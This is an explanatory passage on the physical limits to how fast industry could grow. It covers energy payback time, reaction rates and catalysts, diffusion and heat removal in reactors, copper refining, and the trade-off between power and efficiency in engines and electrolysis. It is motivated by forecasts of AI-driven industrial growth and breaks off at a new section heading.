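# Physical limits on the rate of energy conversion and the speed of technological growth

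## What a limit on the speed of growth would be

Physical limits on growth are bounds that physics and chemistry place on how fast, or how far, a stock of machines, buildings or living things can increase. Making any of these takes energy, and a power station, solar panel or leaf can supply only a limited amount each second. A stock that has to power its own expansion therefore cannot expand arbitrarily fast. Estimates of how fast industry could grow range from a few per cent a year to doubling within a year or even within weeks.

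The question has become practical because some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to take over human labour. If machines could build and run more machines without people, the supply of workers would no longer limit how fast industry grows. The limit might instead be how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Very fast growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion.

### Power, free energy and entropy production

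Power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts (joules per second). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 above 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules). That averages about 19 terawatts (19 trillion watts), or a little over two kilowatts for each of some eight billion people.

Strictly speaking nothing uses energy up, since the total never changes. What a furnace or a living cell does use up is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work under given conditions. For chemistry at constant temperature and pressure the relevant quantity is the Gibbs free energy, G, and it changes in a reaction by

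ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where ΔH is the change in heat content, T the absolute temperature in kelvins and ΔS the change in entropy (roughly, in how many ways the system's energy and matter could arrange themselves). The most work that a reaction can do, apart from pushing back the air around it, is the amount by which G falls.

When two grams of hydrogen combine with oxygen to make liquid water at 25 °C (298 kelvins), the heat content falls by 286 kilojoules. The entropy also falls, because two gases become a liquid, and TΔS is −49 kilojoules. G therefore falls by 286 − 49 = 237 kilojoules. A perfect fuel cell could turn 237 of the 286 kilojoules into electricity but would have to release the other 49 as heat.

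If the same hydrogen burns in an open flame and all the heat escapes, the surroundings receive 286 kilojoules at 298 kelvins, which raises their entropy by about 960 joules per kelvin. The entropy of the hydrogen and oxygen falls by about 163 joules per kelvin as they become water. The difference, roughly 797 joules per kelvin, is the flame's entropy production, which is the entropy a process creates in the system and surroundings together. Under the second law of thermodynamics, it cannot be negative. Multiplying it by 298 kelvins gives about 237 kilojoules, the work the fuel cell could have done and the flame did not. In any process, entropy production times the temperature of the surroundings equals the work lost in this way, so entropy production is used to measure how irreversible a process is.

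Growth depends specifically on free energy. The sea holds far more heat than burning all the coal in the ground would release, but heat at the temperature of its surroundings cannot be used to smelt iron. Energy statistics record the heat content of fuels, which for coal, oil and gas is close enough to their free energy to be used in its place in rough estimates.

### Growth rates and doubling times

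A quantity M grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size:

dM/dt = λM, and so M(t) = M₀ exp(λt)

The constant λ is the growth rate. Setting M equal to 2M₀ gives a doubling time of 0.693/λ, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

| Growth rate λ, per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
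| 0.023 | 30 years | 300 years |
| 0.035 | 20 years | 200 years |
| 0.17 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 36 | 1 week | 10 weeks |

A small λ is nearly equal to the annual percentage increase, but as λ gets larger the annual increase becomes noticeably higher than λ, because growth compounds within the year. For example, a λ of 0.69 means an increase of 100 per cent in a year.

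World energy use has grown at close to the rate in the top row of the table. The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, takes 2.3 per cent a year as representative of the past century, which is a factor of ten every hundred years. Growth has been slower lately, at 1.7 per cent in 2025 according to the Energy Institute.

### Rate limits and ceilings

A physical limit on growth can be either a rate limit or a ceiling. A rate limit bounds how fast something can grow, whatever its size, while a ceiling bounds how large or efficient it can become, however long it takes.

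The best-known debate about growth, which the report *The Limits to Growth* opened in 1972, is mostly about how far growth can go, and so is Murphy's argument. He calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year from its present-day 18 terawatts, it would exceed all the sunlight striking the Earth in just over 400 years. He uses this to show that such growth has to stop, and fairly soon by the standards of a civilization, rather than to forecast energy use.

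A ceiling on energy use does not determine how fast growth approaches it. Growing from 18 terawatts to the power of the sunlight striking the Earth requires a little over 13 doublings. That would take four centuries at 2.3 per cent a year, 13 years at one doubling a year, and just over a year at one doubling a month. If anything, Murphy's reasoning implies that fast growth would be brief, not that growth has to be slow.

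The simplest equation for growth towards a ceiling keeps the two apart as well:

dM/dt = λM(1 − M/K)

Here K is the ceiling and λ is the growth rate while M is still small. The two are independent. K affects the speed of growth only once M is a sizeable fraction of K, and the world's energy use of 18 terawatts is about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight Earth receives. An argument that industry must grow slowly today therefore has to include a reason for λ to be small other than a small K.

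### The basic inequality

The law of energy conservation does supply a bound on λ. Suppose that a stock of capital has a mass of M kilograms and delivers p watts for every kilogram. This is its power density by mass. Suppose also that each new kilogram costs e joules to build, counting everything from the raw materials onward (its embodied energy). The stock delivers pM joules each second. If every one of those joules went into new capital, the stock would gain pM/e kilograms a second:

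dM/dt = (p/e)M

This is exponential growth with λ = p/e. Any energy spent on something else makes growth slower, so in general

λ ≤ p/e

The ratio p/e has units of "per second", as a growth rate should, because p is in watts per kilogram and e is in joules per kilogram. Its inverse, e/p, is the time capital takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. For a solar farm or a power station, this is the energy payback time.

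The derivation assumes that new capital has the same p and e as the old and starts work at once, although in practice some time always passes between committing an input and getting the first output. It also leaves out stored energy. A seed grows for a while on its own starch, and a factory complex could grow on somebody else's electricity, but neither can keep doubling that way.

### What the inequality gives for the present world

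The world as a whole is a useful example, though the answer is not a forecast. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the dry weight of all solid objects that people have made and still use. The total was about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, equal to the dry weight of all living things, though the date when the two became equal is uncertain by six years either way. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel.

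Dividing Murphy's 18 terawatts by 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms gives a p of 0.016 watts per kilogram, or about half a megajoule per kilogram per year. For e, we can assume 3 megajoules per kilogram, which is a round number and not a measurement. Gravel takes around 0.1, concrete around 1, brick about 3, steel about 20 and aluminium more than 150, so the average for a stock of mostly concrete and gravel should be a few megajoules at most.

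Rebuilding the whole stock would then take 3.3 × 10²¹ joules, a little under six years of the world's energy. By the inequality, λ is at most 0.17 per year. The corresponding doubling time is four years rather than six, because the new capital would deliver energy while the rest was still being built.

The doubling time is proportional to the guess for e. It would be 16 months at 1 megajoule per kilogram and 13 years at 10 megajoules per kilogram.

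Actual growth is much slower. Elhacham and colleagues found that human-made mass has doubled roughly every 20 years over the past century, a λ of about 0.035, or one fifth of the bound. Even during the building boom after the Second World War, yearly growth peaked at just over 5 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from how people use energy. The stock has been growing by about 30 billion tonnes a year. At 3 megajoules per kilogram, that takes 90 exajoules, around 15 per cent of the world's supply. Most of the rest goes on running what already exists, such as heating homes and moving cars. A cruder estimate, based on industry's energy use, gives a similar share. Industry took nearly a third of the world's primary energy in 2004, and according to MIT News five materials (steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium) account for roughly half of the energy that manufacturing uses. Together, these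 figures imply that the five materials take about a sixth of the world's primary energy. The two estimates agree more closely than their accuracy justifies, because a good deal of paper and plastic is packaging that never joins the stock.

Some of the building is also only replacement. If a fraction f of the energy goes into construction, and a fraction δ of the stock wears out or comes down each year, the growth rate is

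λ = f(p/e) − δ

Biologists use much the same balance for microbes. In *The Community Simulator*, a software package for microbial ecology, each cell needs a fixed amount of power for maintenance, and the population grows in proportion to the energy flux left over.

If e is the fuel that goes into the kiln, it already includes the heat that goes up the chimney. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply currently goes to waste as heat. Cutting the bound by two-thirds for that reason would count the loss twice. Better kilns would waste less heat and so lower e.

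The inequality also leaves out inputs such as workers, ore, savings and demand for the building. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, a study that mapped the mass of buildings and roads in the United States, notes that the world's material stock has grown almost exactly in step with inflation-adjusted economic output. This is what one would expect if demand and investment set the pace of growth and conservation of energy was far from limiting it.

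The inequality is about as secure as anything in physics, but the number 0.17 describes a particular stock rather than a law of nature, and most of that stock is roads and buildings that deliver no power. A system consisting only of mines, factories and power plants would deliver more watts per kilogram. It would also take more joules per kilogram to build, because it would contain more steel and less gravel. We cannot say whether its bound would be higher or lower without figures for both. Whether physics forces growth to be slow depends on how high p can go and how low e can go.

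### Three kinds of technological growth

"The speed of technological growth" can mean how fast physical capital such as machines, buildings and power plants grows, how fast devices improve in what they can do, or how fast discoveries are made. The inequality λ ≤ p/e applies directly only to the growth of physical capital.

Lighting shows how device improvement differs. Murphy traces it from candles through gas lamps and incandescent bulbs to light-emitting diodes, and finds that light per watt has risen about tenfold per century. Diodes give ten times as much light per watt as incandescent bulbs and are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light, which the historical trend would reach before 2100. Physics sets this maximum but gives no comparable rule for how quickly lamps may approach it, because a better lamp need not be heavier than the one it replaces or take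 more energy to make, and a factory can use one good design in every lamp it makes afterwards.

Discovery is even less closely tied to the energy budget. Laboratories need equipment and power, but they produce knowledge, and there is no fixed number of joules per finding to use in place of e. The pace of discovery depends more on how long experiments take and how many people or machines can usefully work on a problem at once.

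The three do affect one another, since discoveries and better devices change p and e. In *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013) asked whether the world could double its output of the same five materials by 2050 while halving the energy spent on them, which would require cutting the energy per tonne by 75 per cent. They considered technical strategies regardless of cost, and according to MIT News, even an optimistic scenario fell short. If e for the whole human-made stock fell by 75 per cent, the four-year doubling time in the world example would become one year. A bound calculated for today's methods can therefore loosen during growth, and anyone arguing from such a bound to slow growth over decades has to say how far p and e can still change.

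## How fast chemical reactions can run

Free energy determines which way a reaction can go, but not how fast. Hydrogen and oxygen release a lot of free energy when they form water, but according to LibreTexts' *Catalysts and Catalysis*, the two gases can stay mixed indefinitely without any detectable reaction. Lowering a heated platinum wire into the mixture sets off a reaction, and the heat from the reaction makes the wire glow red.

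Reaction speed matters for growth because chemical reactions produce steel, copper, cement, plastics and silicon. A stock of machines cannot grow faster than reactions supply its materials, even if there is energy to spare. If those reactions were slow enough, they would limit growth more tightly than λ ≤ p/e.

### Activation barriers

Molecules usually have to stretch or break old bonds before they can form new ones, and the arrangement they pass through has a higher free energy than their starting arrangement. This difference in free energy is the activation barrier. The National Academies' *Beyond the Molecular Frontier* (2003) says a transformation can occur "when molecules collide with sufficient energy". That energy comes from random thermal motion, and at any moment very few molecules have enough of it.

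Svante Arrhenius described the effect of temperature in 1889 with the law

k = A exp(−E_a/RT)

Here k is the rate constant. For a reaction in which a single molecule rearranges or falls apart, k is the average number of times per second that any one molecule would react. E_a is the activation energy in joules per mole, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. A is roughly the number of attempts per second, and the exponential is roughly the fraction of those attempts that have enough energy. Chemists find A and E_a by measuring the rate at several temperatures, because the law does not give their values.

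Henry Eyring's equation of 1935 replaces A with something that can be calculated:

k = (k_B T/h) exp(−ΔG‡/RT)

ΔG‡ is the activation barrier, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). At 300 kelvins, k_B T/h is about 6 × 10¹² per second. With no barrier, a molecule would therefore react within a fraction of a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), about as long as one vibration of a chemical bond.

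At 300 kelvins, RT is 2.49 kilojoules per mole, so a barrier of 80 kilojoules per mole gives an exponent of −32 and an exponential of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying by 6.25 × 10¹² gives 0.07 events per second, or an average wait of 14 seconds. At 400 kelvins, the same calculation gives about 300 events per second. The table shows the average wait, 1/k, for other barriers.

| Barrier, kJ/mol | Average wait at 300 K | Average wait at 400 K |
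|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5 microseconds | 20 nanoseconds |
| 60 | 4.5 milliseconds | 8 microseconds |
| 80 | 14 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| 120 | 4 years | 9 minutes |
| 160 | about 40 million years | 3 years |

A reaction's rate depends exponentially on the ratio of its energy barrier to the temperature, so its speed at room temperature is a poor guide to how fast people could make it go. Heating by a hundred degrees can shorten a reaction from four years to nine minutes.

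### Catalysts

A catalyst gives the molecules another route with a lower energy barrier and is unchanged at the end. If the barrier is 20 kilojoules per mole lower, the rate at 300 kelvins rises by a factor of exp(20/2.49), about 3,000. This speeds up the 80-kilojoule reaction nearly as much as heating it to 400 kelvins would.

A catalyst does not change a reaction's equilibrium, because it speeds up the forward and reverse reactions equally (Flowers, Neth and colleagues, *Catalysis*). Nitrogen and hydrogen release heat when they combine to form ammonia, so heating the mixture makes the reaction faster but leaves less ammonia at equilibrium. Manufacturers therefore need a catalyst to get a decent rate at a moderate temperature, and high pressure to get a decent yield. In a worked example in *Fundamentals of Chemical Reaction Engineering* (Davis and Davis, 2003), ammonia makes up 36 per cent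 of the molecules at equilibrium under 300 atmospheres but only 16 per cent under 100.

Catalysts have their own limit, which chemists call the Sabatier maximum. A solid catalyst has to hold molecules tightly enough to break their bonds but loosely enough to let the products leave. Extance's *How a new strategy aims to break the catalytic speed limit* describes the best surface as a compromise between the two. The compromise applies when how tightly the surface holds molecules stays the same. Paul Dauenhauer and colleagues propose varying it thousands or millions of times a second, so that the surface suits each half of the reaction in turn. The University of Minnesota's *Energy researchers break the catalytic speed limit* announced dramatic increases in rate from doing this. It is too early to count on such gains in a factory, and many industrial reactions would not benefit much because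 something other than the catalyst limits their speed.

A catalyst's turnover frequency is the number of times per second that each of its active sites completes its cycle. Davis and Davis report that this is commonly between 0.01 and 1 in practical applications. Much slower reactions are of no practical use, and the rate of faster ones starts to depend on how quickly molecules and heat can move. Catalysts can exceed this range even under mild conditions. Davis and Davis calculate 8 turnovers per second for palladium adding hydrogen to cyclohexene at 35 °C in a stirred flask.

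### Diffusion and heat removal

Molecules have to meet before they can react. In a liquid they wander about at random, and the number of molecules that bump into a target of radius R each second is

k_on = 4πDcR

where c is their concentration and D is the diffusion constant, which measures how fast they spread. For a small molecule in water D is around 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. With a target one nanometre in radius and a concentration of one millimole per litre, the formula gives about 8 million encounters a second. Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps blood to carry carbon dioxide, gets through roughly a million molecules a second, so evolution has left rather little room for improvement there.

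A thinner liquid would speed up the encounters, since D is inversely proportional to viscosity, but there is a minimum viscosity. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) uses this minimum to derive an upper bound on the encounter rate at a given temperature. Concentration has practical limits too. The highest concentrations found inside cells are around 100 millimoles per litre.

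For industry, the distances matter more. Diffusion over a distance L takes a time of about L²/D. In water that is a tenth of a second for ten micrometres, a quarter of an hour for a millimetre and more than a day for a centimetre. Stirring solves the problem in open liquid, but it does nothing inside the pores of a catalyst pellet. There engineers use the Weisz–Prater criterion, which compares the rate of reaction with the rate of diffusion:

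Φ = rL²/(Dc)

Here r is the reaction rate per unit of volume, L is the radius of the pellet and c is the concentration at its surface. When Φ is well below 1, reactants reach the whole pellet. When Φ is far above 1, they run out near the surface and no reaction happens in the middle. The highest rate that uses the whole pellet is therefore about Dc/L², and halving the radius quadruples that rate.

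Removing heat is difficult for a similar reason, because a reactor produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its walls. If a reaction consumes 10 moles per cubic metre per second and releases 100 kilojoules per mole, it produces a megawatt of heat per cubic metre. A tank two metres across has two square metres of side wall for each cubic metre of contents. If the coolant is 30 degrees colder than the contents and the wall transfers a typical 500 watts per square metre per degree, the wall removes only 30 kilowatts per cubic metre. A tube 2.5 centimetres across has 80 times as much wall for its volume, so it can remove 2.4 megawatts per cubic metre, more than the reaction produces.

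As the tank warms, the reaction speeds up. With a barrier of 80 kilojoules per mole, ten degrees of warming near room temperature almost triples the reaction rate and therefore the rate at which it releases heat, which warms the tank further. Chemical engineers call this thermal runaway, and it is a good reason to run a large tank more slowly than its chemistry would permit.

### Copper refining

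In electrochemistry the reaction rate can be read off an ammeter. Copper refining is a good example because it is among the slowest steps in making electrical equipment. Slabs of impure copper dissolve in a bath of acid, and an electric current deposits pure copper on a plate at the other side. Every copper ion takes up two electrons, so the mass deposited per square metre in a time t is

m = iMt/(2F)

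where i is the current density in amperes per square metre, M is the molar mass of copper (63.5 grams) and F is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs). At 300 amperes per square metre, a typical industrial value, the plate gains 8.5 kilograms per square metre per day. After a week it carries 60 kilograms per square metre, a layer nearly 7 millimetres thick, and the refinery takes it out.

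Why not turn up the current? Copper ions have to diffuse through a thin layer of still liquid next to the plate, and the fastest they can arrive corresponds to a current density of

i_max = 2FDc/δ

With a layer thickness δ of 0.1 millimetres, a concentration of 700 moles per cubic metre and a D of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, this comes to about 800 amperes per square metre. Problems start well below that current. As ions become scarce near the plate, any bump on its surface extends into liquid with more copper ions, so it collects more copper than the surface around it and grows even faster. The bumps become branching needles, or dendrites, which trap impurities and can cross the bath and short-circuit it. A higher current also needs a higher voltage, and the extra energy becomes heat.

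The week therefore follows from diffusion in a particular kind of bath, and 300 amperes per square metre is probably not a fundamental limit. Manufacturers of copper foil for circuit boards run at several thousand amperes per square metre by pumping the liquid quickly past a rotating drum, which makes the still layer much thinner. A refinery could not simply copy them, because they start from copper that is already pure and their foil is too thin for bumps to grow very far.

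### The Weisz window

The chemical engineer Paul Weisz, for whom the criterion above is named, surveyed the whole range of reaction rates in a short 1982 article, "The science of the possible". He pointed out that useful reactors and living tissue both work within a narrow band of rates per unit of volume. Engineers call this band the Weisz window and usually quote it as 1 to 10 moles per cubic metre per second for industrial catalysis.

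Reaction rates in living tissue are somewhat lower. A resting person gives off about 100 watts and has a volume of about 70 litres. Burning sugar releases 470 kilojoules per mole of oxygen, so the body uses 0.003 moles of oxygen per cubic metre per second. Muscle at maximum effort uses around a hundred times as much per cubic metre. Industrial fermentation runs at a similar rate to muscle at that level. *Intensification of Enzymatic Sorbityl Laurate Production in Dissolved and Neat Systems* gives a rate of 82 grams per litre per hour for ethanol, which is 0.5 moles per cubic metre per second.

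| | Moles per cubic metre per second |
|---|---|
| Person at rest (oxygen) | 0.003 |
| Muscle at full effort (oxygen) | 0.3 |
| Ethanol fermentation (ethanol) | 0.5 |
| Industrial catalytic reactors | 1 to 10 |
| Hydrogen rocket engine (hydrogen) | about 30,000 |
| Gas in which every collision causes a reaction | about 4 billion |

The last row uses an upper limit from Cheresources, a chemical engineering website, for two gases mixed in equal parts at atmospheric pressure and 300 kelvins. A reaction at this limit would finish in nanoseconds. The band is narrow compared with that, or even with the rocket engine, and it lies far below the rate at which molecules can react.

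Given the size of the equipment, physics explains the top of the band quite well. *Organic and Metal–Organic Polymer-Based Catalysts* gives 5 to 10 millimetres as the usual size of pellets in industrial fixed beds, where gas or liquid flows through a packed mass of catalyst. For a pellet 5 millimetres across, with a D of 10⁻⁶ square metres per second in its pores and 25 moles of gas per cubic metre at its surface, Dc/L² is 4 moles per cubic metre per second. For muscle, where oxygen travels about 20 micrometres from the nearest capillary and the blood supplies only about 0.1 moles of dissolved oxygen per cubic metre, it is 0.5. The inputs are rough, but both results are close to the actual rates.

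Smaller pellets would allow faster reactions, but they also resist the flow more, and below about 2 millimetres they are unsuitable for fixed beds, partly because of the cost of pumping gas through them. In laboratories, where pumping costs hardly matter, reactors can produce more from a given volume. The microreactor in *A process monitoring microreactor assembly for real-time reaction analysis* produced up to 2.8 times as much methyl acetate as conventional batch reactors at the same temperature and catalyst concentration. In *Hydroxyapatite as an Enzyme Carrier in Continuous-Flow Biocatalysis*, moving an enzyme reaction from a batch vessel to a flow system raised output per unit of volume 33-fold, or 39-fold with a better mix of reagents. Output per hour less than doubled, however, so most of the gain came from using a smaller volume.

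Economics sets the lower end of the band. The sorbityl laurate study uses 10 grams per litre per hour as the threshold for making a bulk chemical feasibly, because a slower process needs too large a reactor for the amount it produces. For ethanol, this is 0.06 moles per cubic metre per second. Slower processes are physically possible. In sewage works, microbes digest dilute waste for hours or days in large, fairly cheap basins.

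### From slow reactions to slow industry

Someone who wants to conclude from all this that industry must grow slowly needs roughly these premises:

1. Most useful reactions are slow under ordinary conditions.
2. Heat and catalysts can speed them up only until diffusion and heat removal take over.
3. Each cubic metre of plant therefore produces materials at a limited rate.
4. New plant consists of such materials, so plant cannot grow faster than it turns them out.
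5. That rate is low enough to keep growth slow.

The first claim is true at room temperature, and Scientific American's *Speeding up reactions* calls it "bad news for industrial processes", but little follows from it because industry seldom works at room temperature without a catalyst. The next two claims are right for any given plant design, though engineers chose the design partly to save money.

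Slow chemistry does not limit total production, because a company can build more reactors, and a thousand reactors produce a thousand times as much as one. But a thousand reactors also contain a thousand times as much steel, and each still takes just as long to produce its own weight in materials. The argument about growth therefore depends entirely on the fifth premise, which is a quantitative claim.

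By rough estimate, a chemical plant or copper refinery can produce its own weight in about one day to five weeks. The economic minimum of 10 grams per litre per hour is 10 kilograms per cubic metre per hour. If the vessel, pumps, pipes and foundations weigh 5 tonnes per cubic metre of reactor (a guess, but not an especially low one), a plant running at that rate produces its own weight in three weeks. At 1 mole per cubic metre per second, with a product of 50 grams per mole, the same plant takes a little over a day. A copper refinery is slower. It produces 8.5 kilograms a day per square metre of plate, so if its tanks, slabs and liquid weigh 300 kilograms per square metre, it takes about five weeks.

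These figures omit the additional equipment needed to turn materials into machines such as fermenters. But human-made mass has been doubling about every 20 years, which is about 200 times as long as the copper refinery takes to produce its own weight in copper. Reaction rates are far too high to explain such slow growth.

The time each step takes slows a growing economy even when throughput is ample. Doubling the number of refining baths doubles the copper produced per day, but every plate still spends a week in its bath, so the first copper from a new mine is delayed by that week.

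Redesigning a step can often shorten it. A refinery that took its plates out at 1 millimetre instead of 7 would need one day rather than seven, but it would have to handle seven times as many plates. Builders conventionally allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength, but factories that cure it with steam can lift a beam out of its mould the next day. Even after such changes, heat and molecules need time to get through whatever thickness the product must have. Some steps also cannot begin until others have finished, so ten week-long steps in sequence take ten weeks, even with a thousand plants working in parallel.

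## Why faster energy conversion wastes more energy

Speeding up a step usually takes more energy as well as more equipment, as it does in copper refining. Engines and batteries behave in much the same way, because heat, charge and molecules flow only when a difference in temperature, voltage or concentration drives them. A faster flow needs a larger difference, which produces more entropy.

Whether the second law of thermodynamics keeps industrial growth slow depends on how much extra energy faster conversion wastes.

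### Carnot's limit and zero power

A heat engine takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. The largest fraction that it can turn into work is the Carnot efficiency, after the French engineer Sadi Carnot:

η_C = 1 − T_c/T_h

T_h and T_c are the absolute temperatures of the hot source and the cold surroundings. If T_h is 800 kelvins and T_c is 300 kelvins, η_C is 62.5 per cent.

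An engine reaches the Carnot efficiency only if it produces no entropy. When an amount of heat Q passes from a temperature T₁ to a lower temperature T₂, it produces entropy equal to Q(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). The steam or gas inside a perfect engine would therefore have to be at 800 kelvins to take in heat from a source at 800 kelvins, but no heat flows between two things at the same temperature. As an engine gets closer to the Carnot efficiency, each cycle takes longer and its power falls towards zero.

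When a kilojoule of heat passes from the source to steam at 799 kelvins, it produces 0.0016 joules per kelvin of entropy. Multiplying by 300 kelvins gives a loss of about half a joule of work. If the steam is at 600 kelvins, the loss is 125 joules. The heat flows about 200 times as fast, but each kilojoule loses about 270 times as much work.

### Why maximum power can mean 50 per cent efficiency

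The simplest case to work out is a battery with a voltage V and an internal resistance r. If it supplies a current I, the power that reaches the load is

P = VI − I²r

and the I²r heats the battery. The efficiency η is the fraction of the power that reaches the load, or 1 − Ir/V. Power is greatest when its derivative, V − 2Ir, is zero. This gives I = V/2r, a maximum power of V²/4r and an efficiency of 50 per cent. The load then has the same resistance as the battery, which engineers call a matched load. At any other efficiency,

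P/P_max = 4η(1 − η)

A 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 0.01 ohms can deliver at most 3,600 watts, at a current of 600 amperes, while another 3,600 watts heat the battery. At 90 per cent efficiency it delivers 1,300 watts, and at 99 per cent only 140. Drawing more than 600 amperes would reduce both power and efficiency.

Efficiency is 50 per cent at maximum power, but it can be higher at lower power. Electricity companies run their generators at well above 50 per cent efficiency because they would rather build a larger generator than waste half the energy.

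### The Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency

A similar calculation works for heat engines. Suppose that heat enters the engine at a rate K(T_h − T_w), where T_w is the temperature of the working fluid as it takes in heat and K is a thermal conductance, in watts per kelvin. If everything else in the engine is reversible, its efficiency is 1 − T_c/T_w and its power is

P = K(T_h − T_w)(1 − T_c/T_w)

A hotter fluid turns more of its heat into work but takes in less heat. Setting the derivative with respect to T_w to zero gives T_w = √(T_h T_c), and the efficiency at maximum power is

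η = 1 − √(T_c/T_h)

For 800 and 300 kelvins, this is 39 per cent. The table shows how the same engine performs at other fluid temperatures if K is one megawatt per kelvin.

| Fluid temperature, K | Efficiency | Heat taken in, MW | Power, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 39% | 310 | 120 |
| 600 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 667 | 55% | 133 | 73 |
| 750 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 789 | 62% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 800 | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |

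Raising the efficiency from 39 to 50 per cent reduces the power by only a sixth, but gaining the last few points removes nearly all of it. An equal resistance on the cold side would halve the maximum power but leave the efficiency at that power at 39 per cent.

Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn published the formula in *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975). The paper was at first rejected as "correct but of no interest", according to the University of British Columbia, where both men worked. Novikov and Chambadal had independently derived the result in 1957, but their publications in Russian and French had little impact.

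The 1975 paper also claimed that the formula describes existing engines well. At West Thurrock, a coal-fired power station in England, the Carnot efficiency was 64 per cent, the formula gives 40 and the actual efficiency was 36. For the Canadian CANDU nuclear plant, the three figures are 48, 28 and 30 per cent. The CANDU plant could exceed the formula's figure because the formula gives the efficiency at maximum power, not the highest efficiency an engine can have. The close match is probably partly luck, because real plants also lose work to friction and turbulence, and an operator who pays for fuel has reason to run between maximum power and maximum efficiency.

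The 39 per cent figure also depends on how the losses arise. *Exact bound of power-efficiency trade-off in finite-time thermodynamic cycles* (Zhai, Yue and Sun, 2025) assumes that the entropy a step produces is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. In this model, efficiency at maximum power for the same two temperatures is 45 per cent if nearly all the losses occur while the engine takes in heat, and 31 per cent if they occur while it releases heat. The paper also derives the exact maximum power for any chosen efficiency. *Geometric Formulation of Power-Efficiency Bounds in Carnot-like Engines* (Zhai, 2026) extends this result to losses that depend on time in other ways.

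### A general trade-off

These results all come from particular models, and for years physicists looked for an engine that could combine the Carnot efficiency with useful power. Shiraishi, Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, proved that a very broad class of engines cannot do so. Their bound on average power is

P ≤ Θβη(η_C − η)

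Here β is 1/(k_B T_c), and Θ is a finite quantity that depends on the engine and its state. The last factor is zero at the Carnot efficiency, so the power is also zero.

The proof starts from a minimum for entropy production. If an engine takes in heat Q_h and releases heat Q_c during a cycle of length τ, the entropy production ΔS (in units of k_B) satisfies

(Q_h + Q_c)² ≤ τΘΔS

If Θ is fixed, moving the same heat in half the time doubles the minimum entropy production. The definitions of work W and efficiency imply that η(η_C − η) = WΔS/(βQ_h²). Combining this equation with the minimum entropy production gives the bound on power, W/τ.

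The proof assumes that the engine obeys classical mechanics and that the effect of the heat baths depends only on the engine's present state. It also assumes that a bath does not disturb an engine already in equilibrium with it. Shiraishi and colleagues say these assumptions cover essentially any realistic engine outside the quantum regime.

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when these assumptions fail. In *Hierarchy of entropy production and thermodynamic trade-off relations in non-Markovian systems*, Funo, Van Vu and Saito (2026) derive a bound of the same form for baths with memory. If the bound's prefactor stays finite, an engine still cannot have both Carnot efficiency and nonzero power. But the prefactor can grow without limit as the bath's memory gets longer, and then the bound no longer rules out the combination. In their numerical example, part of the bath stores energy and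 returns it almost without loss. The example shows heat moving back and forth with little dissipation, but it does not show an engine producing work.

Toma, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Carnot Efficiency at Finite Power*, propose a quantum engine made from a superconducting circuit in which photons move between two cavities. In an ordinary engine, the rate of heat-driven transitions grows in proportion to the engine's size, but in theirs it grows as N², where N is the number of photons. The gap to the Carnot efficiency can therefore shrink as 1/N while power grows in proportion to N. They simulated the engine for 2 to 15 photons but have not built it, and the result holds only while photon loss stays small. Photons in such circuits typically carry less than 10⁻²³ joules each, so this exception is not yet relevant to power stations.

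### Overpotential in batteries and electrolysis

Overpotential, the voltage beyond the equilibrium value that drives a reaction at a useful rate, is the chemical counterpart of a temperature difference. Splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen at 25 °C takes at least 237 kilojoules of work per mole. Each molecule of hydrogen requires two electrons, so the minimum voltage is 237,000/(2 × 96,485), or 1.23 volts. At that voltage the reaction is in equilibrium and produces no hydrogen. Industrial cells commonly run at 1.8 to 2 volts.

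Part of the extra voltage lowers the activation barrier. In a simple one-electron step, typically half of this voltage acts on the barrier, so 0.12 volts lowers the barrier by 5.8 kilojoules per mole and makes the reaction ten times as fast at 300 kelvins. Another part drives current through the cell's resistance. The rest makes up for reactants running short at the electrode, and rises steeply as the current approaches the diffusion limit.

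If an electrolysis cell runs at 1.9 volts, of which 0.2 volts is due to resistance, doubling the current adds another 0.2 volts for resistance and about 0.04 for the activation barrier, provided diffusion is not yet a problem. The cell then makes hydrogen twice as fast but uses about 12 per cent more electricity per kilogram. It also gives off about three times as much heat, which can be harder to deal with than the cost of the extra electricity.

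In a battery, overpotential and resistance raise the voltage needed for charging and lower the voltage available in use. For a lithium-ion cell that stores 3 ampere-hours at 3.7 volts and has a resistance of 0.03 ohms, charging in an hour wastes about 2 per cent of the energy stored. Charging in 15 minutes wastes nearly 10 per cent, and the cell produces 4.3 watts of heat instead of 0.27. If lithium ions arrive faster than the electrode can absorb them, they can also form needle-like metal deposits.

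Copper refining is an extreme case. Copper dissolves from one plate and settles on another, so the minimum voltage is close to zero. Refineries apply roughly 0.3 volts, nearly all of it to make the process faster, which uses about 0.9 megajoules per kilogram of copper. If most of the voltage is due to resistance, a refinery running at a tenth of the speed would save most of that electricity but need ten times as many baths for the same output.

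### The maximum power principle

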